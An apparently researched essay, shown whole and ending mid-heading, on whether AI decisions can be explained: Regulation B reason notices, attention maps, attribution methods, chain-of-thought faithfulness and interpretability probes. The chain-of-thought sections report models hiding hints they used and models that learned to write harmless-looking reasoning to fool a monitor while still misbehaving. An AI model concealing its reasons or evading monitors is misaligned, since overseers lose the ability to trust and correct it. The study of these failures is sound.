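The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act comes closest to the law Amodei had in mind. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or explain how to get them. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

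In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must still give reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that lenders cannot simply tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, and the lender would have to mention the profession.

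The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, a few weeks after Amodei published his essay. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own. The bureau may now pursue fewer cases, but state attorneys general and other regulators can also enforce federal consumer finance laws.

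Amodei is therefore right that the law requires lenders to explain refusals, but they only have to state which factors led to the decision. As the CFPB noted in 2023, a lender does not have to explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness, or choose factors whose relevance an applicant would understand. It also doesn't have to describe the computation. A lender could comply with an opaque model if it had a reliable way to identify the main factors behind each refusal.

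Suppose a transformer scores mortgage applications from a form with 20 fields, and the lender approves applicants who score 600 or more. When one applicant scores 520, the lender replaces the applicant's debts with those of a typical successful applicant, and the score rises to 560. Replacing only the short employment history gives 550, and replacing both gives 640. The lender could reasonably report both factors as principal reasons, even though nobody knows how the model combines them.

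This could go wrong, as the example shows. The two changes add 40 and 30 points separately but 120 together, so 50 points come from the combination and can't be assigned to either factor alone. Choosing a different "typical" applicant could also change which factor seems most important. A lender can check many combinations of 20 fields, but if the model reads bank statements and emails, there may be thousands of possible factors, some without an obvious name. A notice that listed the wrong factors would break the law even if the refusal was sound.

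The law therefore bars opaque models from mortgage decisions only when lenders would use them to refuse people without being able to accurately identify the model's main reasons. This is a real obstacle for a language model that reads whole documents. A lender could still use such a model for part of the work, such as copying figures from payslips into a form, and leave the decision to a simpler model whose reasons it can state. To let a transformer make the decision, the lender would need a method that accurately identifies the factors the model relied on, because reasons that merely sound convincing do not meet the legal requirement.

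## Do attention maps and input highlights show why a model decided?

Software can display a transformer's attention weights as an attention map, which puts darker shading on the words or image patches that received more attention. Such a map seems to give a lender an easy way to see which facts the model relied on. If the model refuses an applicant and the darkest words in the file are "missed two payments", the lender would naturally conclude that the missed payments led to the refusal.

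Researchers often use attention maps and input highlights to explain models. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024 of models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images. Attention was the most common source of explanations, and the studies mostly lacked a systematic way to test how good those explanations were.

### The dispute over attention

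*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention maps on recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. The networks judged, for example, whether a film review was positive or whether a hospital discharge summary belonged to a patient with diabetes.

"Attention is not Explanation" (2019) first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output was to a small change in the word, and how much deleting the word changed the output. The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For film reviews, attention's correlation was about 0.37 with the first measure and 0.30 with the second. For messages about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1 with both.

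Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original map made "waste" look like the decisive word. They found different weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the network's output was still 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by 0.006. They argued that the map can't show which word was responsible if the output is the same whichever word gets the attention.

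There were exceptions. When a summary did indicate diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the output too, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis. Attention also agreed much better with the other measures in a simpler network that didn't mix information between words before the attention step, at about 0.65 for film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing lowered the agreement, because a recurrent network's vector for "waste" may also carry information about any other word in the review.

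Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the experiment with altered weights. A trained network calculates its attention weights from parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so no actual network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

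They ran four tests of their own on the same kind of network, and measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier:

- They gave every word equal weight. For news articles, performance hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960), so the network barely needed attention and the task could say little about it. For diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the network from eight random starting points. On some tasks the attention maps differed a lot between these ordinary networks, which makes the alternative maps less surprising.
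- They passed the trained weights to a simpler model that looked at each word in isolation. It scored 0.753 on diabetes with these weights and 0.404 with equal weights, so attention does contain information about which words are useful.
- They trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while making their attention as different as possible. This often worked, but the resulting weights were usually much less helpful to the simpler model. On diabetes, it scored 0.503 with them.

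The fourth test supports Jain and Wallace's main point, since real networks can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may still offer a plausible explanation, but that researchers should be wary of treating it as the only faithful one. So attention weights carry information about the input, but a heavily weighted word didn't necessarily cause the output.

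Neither study used a transformer, but recent results on transformers give similar reasons for caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a language model that had been told not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, where most failures occurred, the model gave the forbidden word in the instruction about 1.1% of its attention when it failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. Someone looking at the attention map could not have told whether the model would use the word. Similarly, in Muhumuza and Kalenzi's chest X-ray study, switching off an attention head that attended to lettering changed few of the model's predictions.

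### Tracing attention through many layers

A transformer mixes information between positions in every layer, so the problem that Jain and Wallace suspected gets worse with depth. Take the sentence "The patient took penicillin and developed a". After the first layer, the vector at "developed" may already contain information about "penicillin". If a head in the next layer attends to "developed", it may be picking up information about "penicillin", but the attention map will highlight only "developed".

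*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) tested a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The paper compared each layer's attention to each word with the effect of blanking out that word. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

To correct for this, they proposed attention rollout, which follows the weights back to the original words. It first adjusts the table of attention weights in each layer:

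A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W contains the attention weights, averaged over the heads. I is the identity matrix, which represents the information that stays at its own position in the residual stream. Multiplying the adjusted tables for all the layers gives each input word's share of the final vector.

Suppose that in the second layer, after this adjustment, the final "a" takes 0.4 from "developed" and 0.6 from its own position. In the first layer, "developed" takes 0.5 from "penicillin", and "a" takes 0.1. The share of "penicillin" is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, although its weight in the second layer's map is zero.

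In Abnar and Zuidema's small transformer, rollout raised the correlation in the last layer from 0.29 to 0.71. It helped much less when DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, judged the sentiment of sentences. In that task, neither rollout nor ordinary attention correlated above 0.13 with the model's sensitivity to each word.

Attention rollout ignores the feed-forward layers and the contents of the value vectors, and it gives the same map whichever output someone wants to explain. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" would be identical to the map for "cat". *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanations, also points out that a token can receive a lot of attention without being important for the final classification.

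Relevance propagation starts from the output instead. It gives the chosen output a fixed amount of relevance and passes this backwards, layer by layer, dividing it according to how much each number contributed to the next:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (cⱼᵢ / Σₖ cₖᵢ) Rᵢ

Rᵢ is the relevance of number i in the later layer, and cⱼᵢ is what number j in the earlier layer contributed to it. For example, if a number with a relevance of 0.6 received 2 from one source and 1 from another, the sources get relevances of 0.4 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer back to the input.

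Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, adapted this idea to BERT and a vision transformer. They corrected the formula for attention and the residual stream, where the simple version fails. They then combined the relevance with the gradient of the chosen output, discarded negative values and multiplied the layers together as in rollout. Their method can produce separate maps for the dog and the cat. Some early versions of the idea were less thorough and did not pass relevance through the feed-forward layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

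These corrections involve choices that can change the map. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, examined a popular later method by Chefer and colleagues, which also discards negative gradients. Using the same model throughout, they found that treating negative gradients as positive produced maps that no longer distinguished between different objects. Keeping the negative signs improved the maps for pictures of two kinds of animal but made them poor for pictures of one. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, suggest that researchers may need to recheck applications of this method, such as highlighting regions of ultrasound images for a model that predicts whether a biopsy is benign or malignant.

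### Four ways to divide the credit

Relevance propagation is one of many attribution methods, which score each part of the input for its contribution to a particular output. Most also work on models other than transformers. Four common approaches can give different scores even for a very simple model.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Removal measures how much the output changes when one input is deleted or replaced with a neutral value.

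Integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline, such as a black image or a patient with no symptoms. The method moves from the baseline x′ to the actual input x in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The scores for all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), the total change in the output.

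Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages the result over every possible order. This takes a lot of computation. A form with 20 fields has more than a million combinations of present and missing fields, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

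Suppose a model diagnoses a disease if a patient has either of two findings:

f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

If a model's output is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where each x is 1 when a finding is present and 0 when it is absent, a patient with both findings has an output of 1. The gradient for the first finding is 1 − x₂, which is 0. Removing that finding leaves the output at 1, so removal also gives it a score of 0. By symmetry, the second finding also scores 0 by both methods. Neither finding appears to matter, although the model would make no diagnosis if both were absent.

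Integrated gradients follow a straight line from a patient with neither finding to the patient with both. Along this line, both findings equal α, which rises from 0 to 1, and the gradient for each is 1 − α. That gradient averages ½, so each finding gets ½. Shapley values average what a finding adds over both possible orders. A finding adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each again gets ½.

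If the disease instead requires both findings, then f = x₁x₂. Removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets full credit. Cui and Fan object to this kind of result by pointing out that a couple would have no child without the man, but the child isn't entirely his achievement. Integrated gradients and Shapley values again give each finding ½.

| Method | Question it answers | Either finding is enough | Both are necessary |
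|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast would the output change if this finding changed slightly? | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Removal | Would the output change without this finding alone? | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | What is this finding's share of the change from the baseline, along a straight line? | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values | How much does this finding add on average, over all orders? | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

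All of these answers are calculated correctly. But a doctor who has learned that the first finding was a laboratory error wants to know whether the diagnosis still stands. She can find out by removing that finding from the input, but not from a score of ½.

Suppose a mortgage applicant's score rises by 40 points with lower debts, 30 with a longer employment history and 120 with both. Shapley values assign 65 points to debts and 55 to employment, because they equally split the extra 50 points gained when both change. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but the lender should not present it as something the model did.

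The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the first example were a patient who already had the second finding, integrated gradients would give both findings 0. With a black baseline, a black pixel in an X-ray always gets a score of 0, even if the dark area is what a radiologist would notice. Some transformers have an extra token that collects information for the final classification. Cui and Fan point out that integrated gradients assign part of the credit to this token, and that this credit is hard to divide among the image patches.

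### Testing the highlights

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a large model, so researchers test these methods indirectly. At minimum, a map should depend on what the model has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained parameters of image classifiers, mostly convolutional networks, with random numbers and drew the maps again. Maps based on plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, produced nearly the same picture after the researchers had randomised the layers closest to the output. Its maps tended to trace the edges of objects, which made them look convincing whether or not the model used those edges. A method that fails this test is of little use for explaining a model, and even a method that passes may still highlight the wrong things.

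Another test is erasure, which deletes what the method highlights. Chefer and colleagues gradually hid the pixels of 50,000 photographs, starting with the most relevant, and measured how well a vision transformer could still classify them. Lower accuracy is better here, because a good map should identify the pixels that the model needs. Over the whole process, accuracy was 17.0% with their method, 20.1% with rollout and 24.0% with attention from one layer. When they hid the least relevant pixels first, higher accuracy was better, and the results were 54.2%, 53.1% and 45.6%, respectively. Their method did best in both tests, though its lead over rollout was small.

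Deletion has its own problems. A model may fail on a photograph with parts deleted because the image is unlike anything in its training data, rather than because the deleted parts mattered. In text, deleting "no" from "the patient has no fever" creates a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) adds that a model may reach the same output in another way when important words are missing, for example when either of two findings is enough.

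Researchers also check whether different methods agree. Jain and Wallace found that gradients and word deletion generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. This is evidence against attention as an explanation, but agreement alone is weak evidence that methods are right. In the example with two findings, gradients and removal both give 0, while integrated gradients and Shapley values both give ½.

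Doctors would probably find it most natural to test the highlights against an expert's judgement. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues did this for convolutional networks that detected diseases in chest X-rays, comparing highlights from several methods with areas that radiologists had outlined. The highlights located disease less accurately than a separate group of radiologists did, and were especially poor for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

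Doctors therefore shouldn't rely on such maps to locate disease. It is less clear whether the maps fail to explain the model's decision, because a mismatch can mean either that the map is wrong or that the model used the wrong part of the image. DeGrave and colleagues' maps of COVID-19 models highlighted lettering that no radiologist would have outlined, and swapping the letters confirmed that the models relied on them.

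Mihaila's study shows a similar difficulty with text. It used BERT on three language tasks and compared the words chosen by 13 baselines, including a random one, with the words people had marked. The best existing methods had F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.40. Mihaila then trained a small network to predict the important words from BERT's attention, using words that people or another language model had marked in other tasks. The network scored between 0.40 and 0.47.

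Agreement with people is the wrong standard for judging whether highlights explain the model's behaviour, though Mihaila argues that it is the more principled standard for high-stakes uses. The small network learned to highlight words that people find important, so if BERT had relied on a shortcut, the highlights could have hidden it.

### A theorem about what attributions cannot guarantee

In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each.

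The theorem also assumes that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave in very different ways near a given input, as neural networks can, and that the user draws conclusions from the scores alone. Under these assumptions, no complete and linear method can guarantee better results than random guessing on certain questions about how small changes to the input would affect the output.

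Suppose a model predicts risk from blood pressure alone. At the baseline pressure of 120 the risk is 0.2, and for a patient with a pressure of 160 it is 0.7. Any complete method must give blood pressure a score of 0.5, the difference between the two risks. In one model, the risk may rise steadily from 120 to 160, so a slightly lower pressure would reduce the patient's risk. In another, the risk may peak at 0.9 when the pressure is 150 and then fall, so a slightly lower pressure would increase it. The score of 0.5 is correct for both models, but it doesn't show whether lowering the pressure slightly would reduce or increase the risk.

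This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean every attribution is useless. Many models may behave more regularly than the theorem allows for, and the theorem does not cover methods that lack either property, such as plain gradients. Someone who can run the model can also enter a pressure of 155 and see how the output changes, instead of relying on the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test once the user has a specific question.

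The theorem matters for the law because people often ask this kind of question. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Shapley values do not reliably provide that information, even when a company calculates them accurately.

### Using highlights to find problems

Attribution is much more useful for suggesting what to test than for proving what caused an output. Without their maps, DeGrave and colleagues might not have thought of swapping the letters. Mondal and Jagtap report that researchers still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models, despite doubts about whether the weights show causes. A misleading map may waste an engineer's afternoon, but a patient or loan applicant who receives it as an explanation may have no way to discover that it is wrong.

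A lender could also use attributions to choose which of an application's 20 fields to test, rerun the model with those fields changed, and report only the factors that the reruns confirmed. This would work less well for a 40-page medical record, because the reruns would not test an important phrase that the attributions had missed.

When a language model writes a long answer, an attribution normally explains the score of one token. A recommendation of 300 tokens would have 300 sets of highlights, and no standard way of combining them gives the reason for the whole recommendation. Gradients and relevance propagation require the model's parameters, so users of a closed model cannot apply them without the company's help.

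## Is a model's written reasoning an explanation?

Users of a closed model can't compute gradients, but they can often read the chain of thought it writes before answering. This text seems to solve the problem of opacity because it sets out the steps in ordinary language. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. To find the perimeter, a model typically writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 13, and adds the three lengths to get 30. Anyone who remembers some geometry can check these steps.

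The text can also be part of the calculation. In a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later tokens. In a 60-layer model, a result from layer 60 can return to layer 1 only if the model writes it as a token and then processes that token. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that any long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the written text, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. They add that people can usually understand this text because models learn to write from human language.

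### Planting hints and altering the reasoning

Researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful in two main ways. In the first, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it. For example, if hints change 30 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 40%.

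In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used a subtle version of this test in which, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the correct option in the prompt was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in the written reasoning, which supported whichever answer the model gave.

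The other test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and made it answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences can't have produced it. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning. One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so it was using the text.

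The effect of written reasoning depended heavily on the task. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60% for algebra problems. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while its algebra score rose from 28% to 43% with reasoning. Larger models also tended to rely less on what they wrote. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion.

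Neither test is conclusive. Altering the reasoning has the same drawbacks as deleting highlighted words, since the model may reach the same answer another way or change it only because the altered text is unlike its training data. Hint tests cover only the influence the researchers planted, so a model that mentions every hint could still leave out other causes of its answer.

### Results for reasoning models

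The models in these early studies wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length. Chen and colleagues tested two of these newer models in 2025 with six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer key in the question's metadata. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed about 25% of the hints it used and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

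Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 reasoning models with public parameters and found higher disclosure rates. On average the models disclosed 69.7% of the hints that changed their answers, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size made little difference. They disclosed 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

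DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his definition of disclosure was broader and the model may have changed. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post about a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also reports difficulty reproducing the original result. Much of the gap seemed to come from the language model that judged whether the reasoning disclosed the hint. An older judge produced a figure close to Chen and colleagues', while a newer one produced a much higher figure for the same texts. Comparisons within one study are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

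The Redwood project covered 30 models, including recent ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints more often than most but rarely mentioned them. But the newest closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out the hint. Automated software also ran nearly all the experiments, and the post gives about an 85% chance that its basic conclusions are accurate.

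In Young's results, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A patient who reads only the final answer could miss an influence mentioned in the reasoning.

Reasoning models do much better on at least one test without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both and gave a sensible-looking argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for some commercial models, but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The test catches only contradictions, so a model with a consistent bias would pass it.

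### Medical and legal questions

Hints are common in medical and legal work. A referral letter often names a suspected diagnosis, and a lawyer who asks for arguments that a dismissal was unfair has put the preferred conclusion in the prompt.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got between 86% and 92% right. When the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, they chose it 74–85% of the time, and their accuracy fell to between 15% and 27%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while those of the other two models almost never did. The researchers searched automatically for references to the hint, so they may have missed subtle ones. They also judged only the explanations given with the answers,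 and Young's results suggest that any longer reasoning behind them may have disclosed more.

By contrast, Turpin and colleagues' trick hardly worked on these newer models. When the correct answer was B in every example but not in the test question, the models answered B only 1–2% of the time.

Afolabi and colleagues also had the models support each step of their reasoning with a quotation from the question. They then hid one quotation at a time and asked again. Hiding a quotation changed the answer only about 10% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that many of the steps did not cause the answer. But they altered the question rather than the written reasoning, and exam questions often contain several clues to the same disease. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. A good doctor could identify the disease without knowing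 the hair colour, but could still honestly mention it when explaining the diagnosis.

In another part of the study, five doctors and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to real patients' questions. The doctors saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and completeness, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Patients may therefore be poor judges of whether to trust a fluent medical answer.

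Comparable tests on legal questions are hard to find. Young took some of his questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine, but he compared models and types of hint rather than subjects. Without such tests, lawyers have little reason to assume that models disclose more when answering legal questions than medical ones.

### Explanation or fragile evidence

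Barez and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025, argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They set four conditions:

- Each step has an effect on the answer.
- The answer depends on the reasoning, not on something the reasoning leaves out.
- The reasoning includes all the important causes.
- The steps follow correct standards of reasoning, such as those of logic or law.

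The last condition is debatable because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but want the written reasoning to be useful to people as well as accurate about the model.

Written reasoning has failed these conditions in different ways. A model may write that a triangle's long side is 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the mistake. In another case, researchers traced a model's internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from a hinted answer, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. Barez and colleagues think such gaps are likely to persist because a transformer carries out many computations in parallel, and a written sequence of steps can describe only some of them.

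They also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being faithful. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 law and finance papers.

One objection is that this standard may be too strict, because people rationalise too. Barez and colleagues reply that a person can be cross-examined using other evidence, such as official documents, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without such a check. Training can also teach a model to leave its real aims out of its written reasoning. And researchers may inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a human mind.

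Korbak and colleagues want to improve AI safety by having automated monitors read models' reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, such as the phrase "Let's hack". This can work even if the reasoning is incomplete, because a suspicious sentence is a good reason to investigate. However, the absence of one doesn't show that the model is safe.

In medicine, too, a hospital has found a problem if a model's reasoning cites a patient's insurance status as a reason to withhold a treatment, but the model may still be biased if its reasoning never mentions insurance. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) warns that explanations can look appropriate for each patient while the recommendations as a whole vary with insurance status or postcode. Only a comparison across many patients would reveal that pattern.

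The two positions are largely compatible. Barez and colleagues also recommend using chain of thought for monitoring, and Korbak and colleagues accept that it is an incomplete record. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers.

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. Training that rewards only correct answers may lead models to write in ways that people can't follow, and new architectures may let them do more of their reasoning without writing anything. Training the reasoning to look good is also risky. When Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that satisfied a monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking text while still misbehaving. A company that trained a medical model to produce reasoning that doctors like could run into the same problem. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview*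 (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When a model needs the steps

Written reasoning should be most reliable when a model cannot do the task without it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, which training could remove. Massachusetts General Hospital applies the distinction to medicine. A model may need to write out its reasoning to diagnose a mysterious illness, but it could recognise an obvious abnormality on an X-ray without doing so. Any explanation it added to the X-ray finding would be a learned habit.

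Running the same questions without written reasoning is a simple way to test whether a model needs it. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only a third as many competition mathematics problems as it did with its longest reasoning, so it needed the text for most of the problems it could solve. Lanham and colleagues' older model scored 68% on MMLU without reasoning and 71% with it, so its answers to many exam questions in medicine and law were probably settled before it wrote any reasoning. Working out a filing deadline that several events have paused and restarted is closer to the mathematics problems, because each date depends on the one before.

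Even a large improvement from written reasoning doesn't prove that the words describe the model's computation. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, but Barez and colleagues cite later work in which specially trained models did improve with meaningless filler. A model that does need its written steps may still leave out why it chose one starting assumption over another.

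### What a doctor or lawyer can infer

A doctor or lawyer can't tell what caused a model's answer from its written reasoning, even if the argument is sound. US law requires a lender's refusal notice to state the factors the lender actually considered, so a lender couldn't copy the reasons from a chain of thought into the notice without further checks. Similarly, if a model cites good kidney function when it recommends a drug, a doctor can't assume it would recommend a different one if the kidneys were failing. Someone has to change the kidney result and run the model again to find out.

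But the written reasoning can still justify the conclusion. The antibiotic tool claims that the guideline and the patient's record support nitrofurantoin. If a doctor confirms this and finds nothing that counts against the drug, the guideline and the patient's condition justify the prescription, even if the model was copying other doctors' habits. Similarly, a judge's written reasons can be good even if the judge started with a hunch.

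Checking the stated steps is enough for a mathematical proof, because no further fact can make a valid proof invalid. One more fact can overturn a diagnosis or a legal argument, so a doctor also has to look for a drug interaction that the model didn't mention, and a lawyer for a later decision that overruled the cited case. Asking the model for the opposing argument also helps, since it can often write a persuasive one for either side. A lawyer who has read the cited decisions, confirmed that they support the argument and searched for contrary authority can put the argument to a court, regardless of what caused the model to write it.

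## What can researchers see inside a transformer?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its answer, so some researchers look for the cause in the model's internal activity. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. The hard part is finding out what the numbers inside a model represent.

### Why a neuron rarely means one thing

Most neurons in a transformer respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore can't read a model's activity like a checklist, with one neuron active only for pregnancy and another only for high blood pressure. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept can't have a neuron of its own.

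Suppose a model has two neurons but needs to represent three features: pregnancy, contract law and baseball. It can give each feature its own direction on a flat page, with 120 degrees between them:

- pregnancy: (1, 0)
- contract law: (−0.5, 0.87)
- baseball: (−0.5, −0.87)

The numbers in brackets are the two neurons' activity levels. All three features change the first neuron's activity, so no single label would fit that neuron.

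Researchers can read how active a feature is by taking the dot product of the model's activity with the feature's direction. If only pregnancy is active, the reading for pregnancy is 1. The reading for contract law is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for baseball is also −0.5, although both should be 0. The model can remove these false readings by replacing negative numbers with zero, as a feed-forward layer does.

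A text about maternity leave might activate both pregnancy and contract law. The two vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1 because the other cancels half of it. Replacing negative numbers with zero doesn't fix this, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely appear together. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a model can save a lot of space this way with only occasional errors. To interpret the model, however, researchers must first find the direction that represents each feature.

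### Probes and patches

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal activity:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a vector from inside the model, and the probe learns w and b during training. The function σ turns the result into a probability. If the probe can predict from h whether new patients are men or women, the model's activity contains that information. Researchers similarly used the numbers that pathology models produced to identify which hospital an image came from.

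A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers test for use with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy part of its activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used patching on OLMo-7B, a language model with public parameters. They asked it to describe imaginary patients with particular diseases. Women made up 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients it described, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98% and 64%.

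The researchers then gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the output of a middle feed-forward layer at the word "Male". They copied this into the same layer while the model was processing the name of the disease, and measured the effect with a rewrite score:

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

p is the probability that the model writes "Male" without the patch, and p* is the probability with it. If the patch raised the probability from 0.06 to 0.53, for example, the score would be 0.47 / 0.94 = 0.5, or half of the largest possible increase.

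Copying the activity unchanged did not reliably switch the patient's gender, but doubling it switched the gender in every description. Race was harder to change. Patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better than patching one, which suggests that the model spreads information about race more widely.

Ahsan and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, in which the model read hospital records of patients with anxiety and judged whether they were at risk of depression. Patching in "female" rather than "male" raised the share of patients it judged to be at risk by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Patching in "Black" rather than "white" raised it by 8.25 points, though this varied a lot with the wording of the prompt.

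Stating the patient's gender or race in the prompt produced differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points. For gender, researchers learned little from the internal method that they couldn't have learned by editing the text. Patching is more useful when there is no single word to edit. Ahsan and colleagues point out that models can detect race from clinical notes even after every explicit mention of it is removed. But doubling the copied numbers may put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, so what changes an answer in the experiment may not be what produces it for an ordinary patient.

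### Maps of medical knowledge

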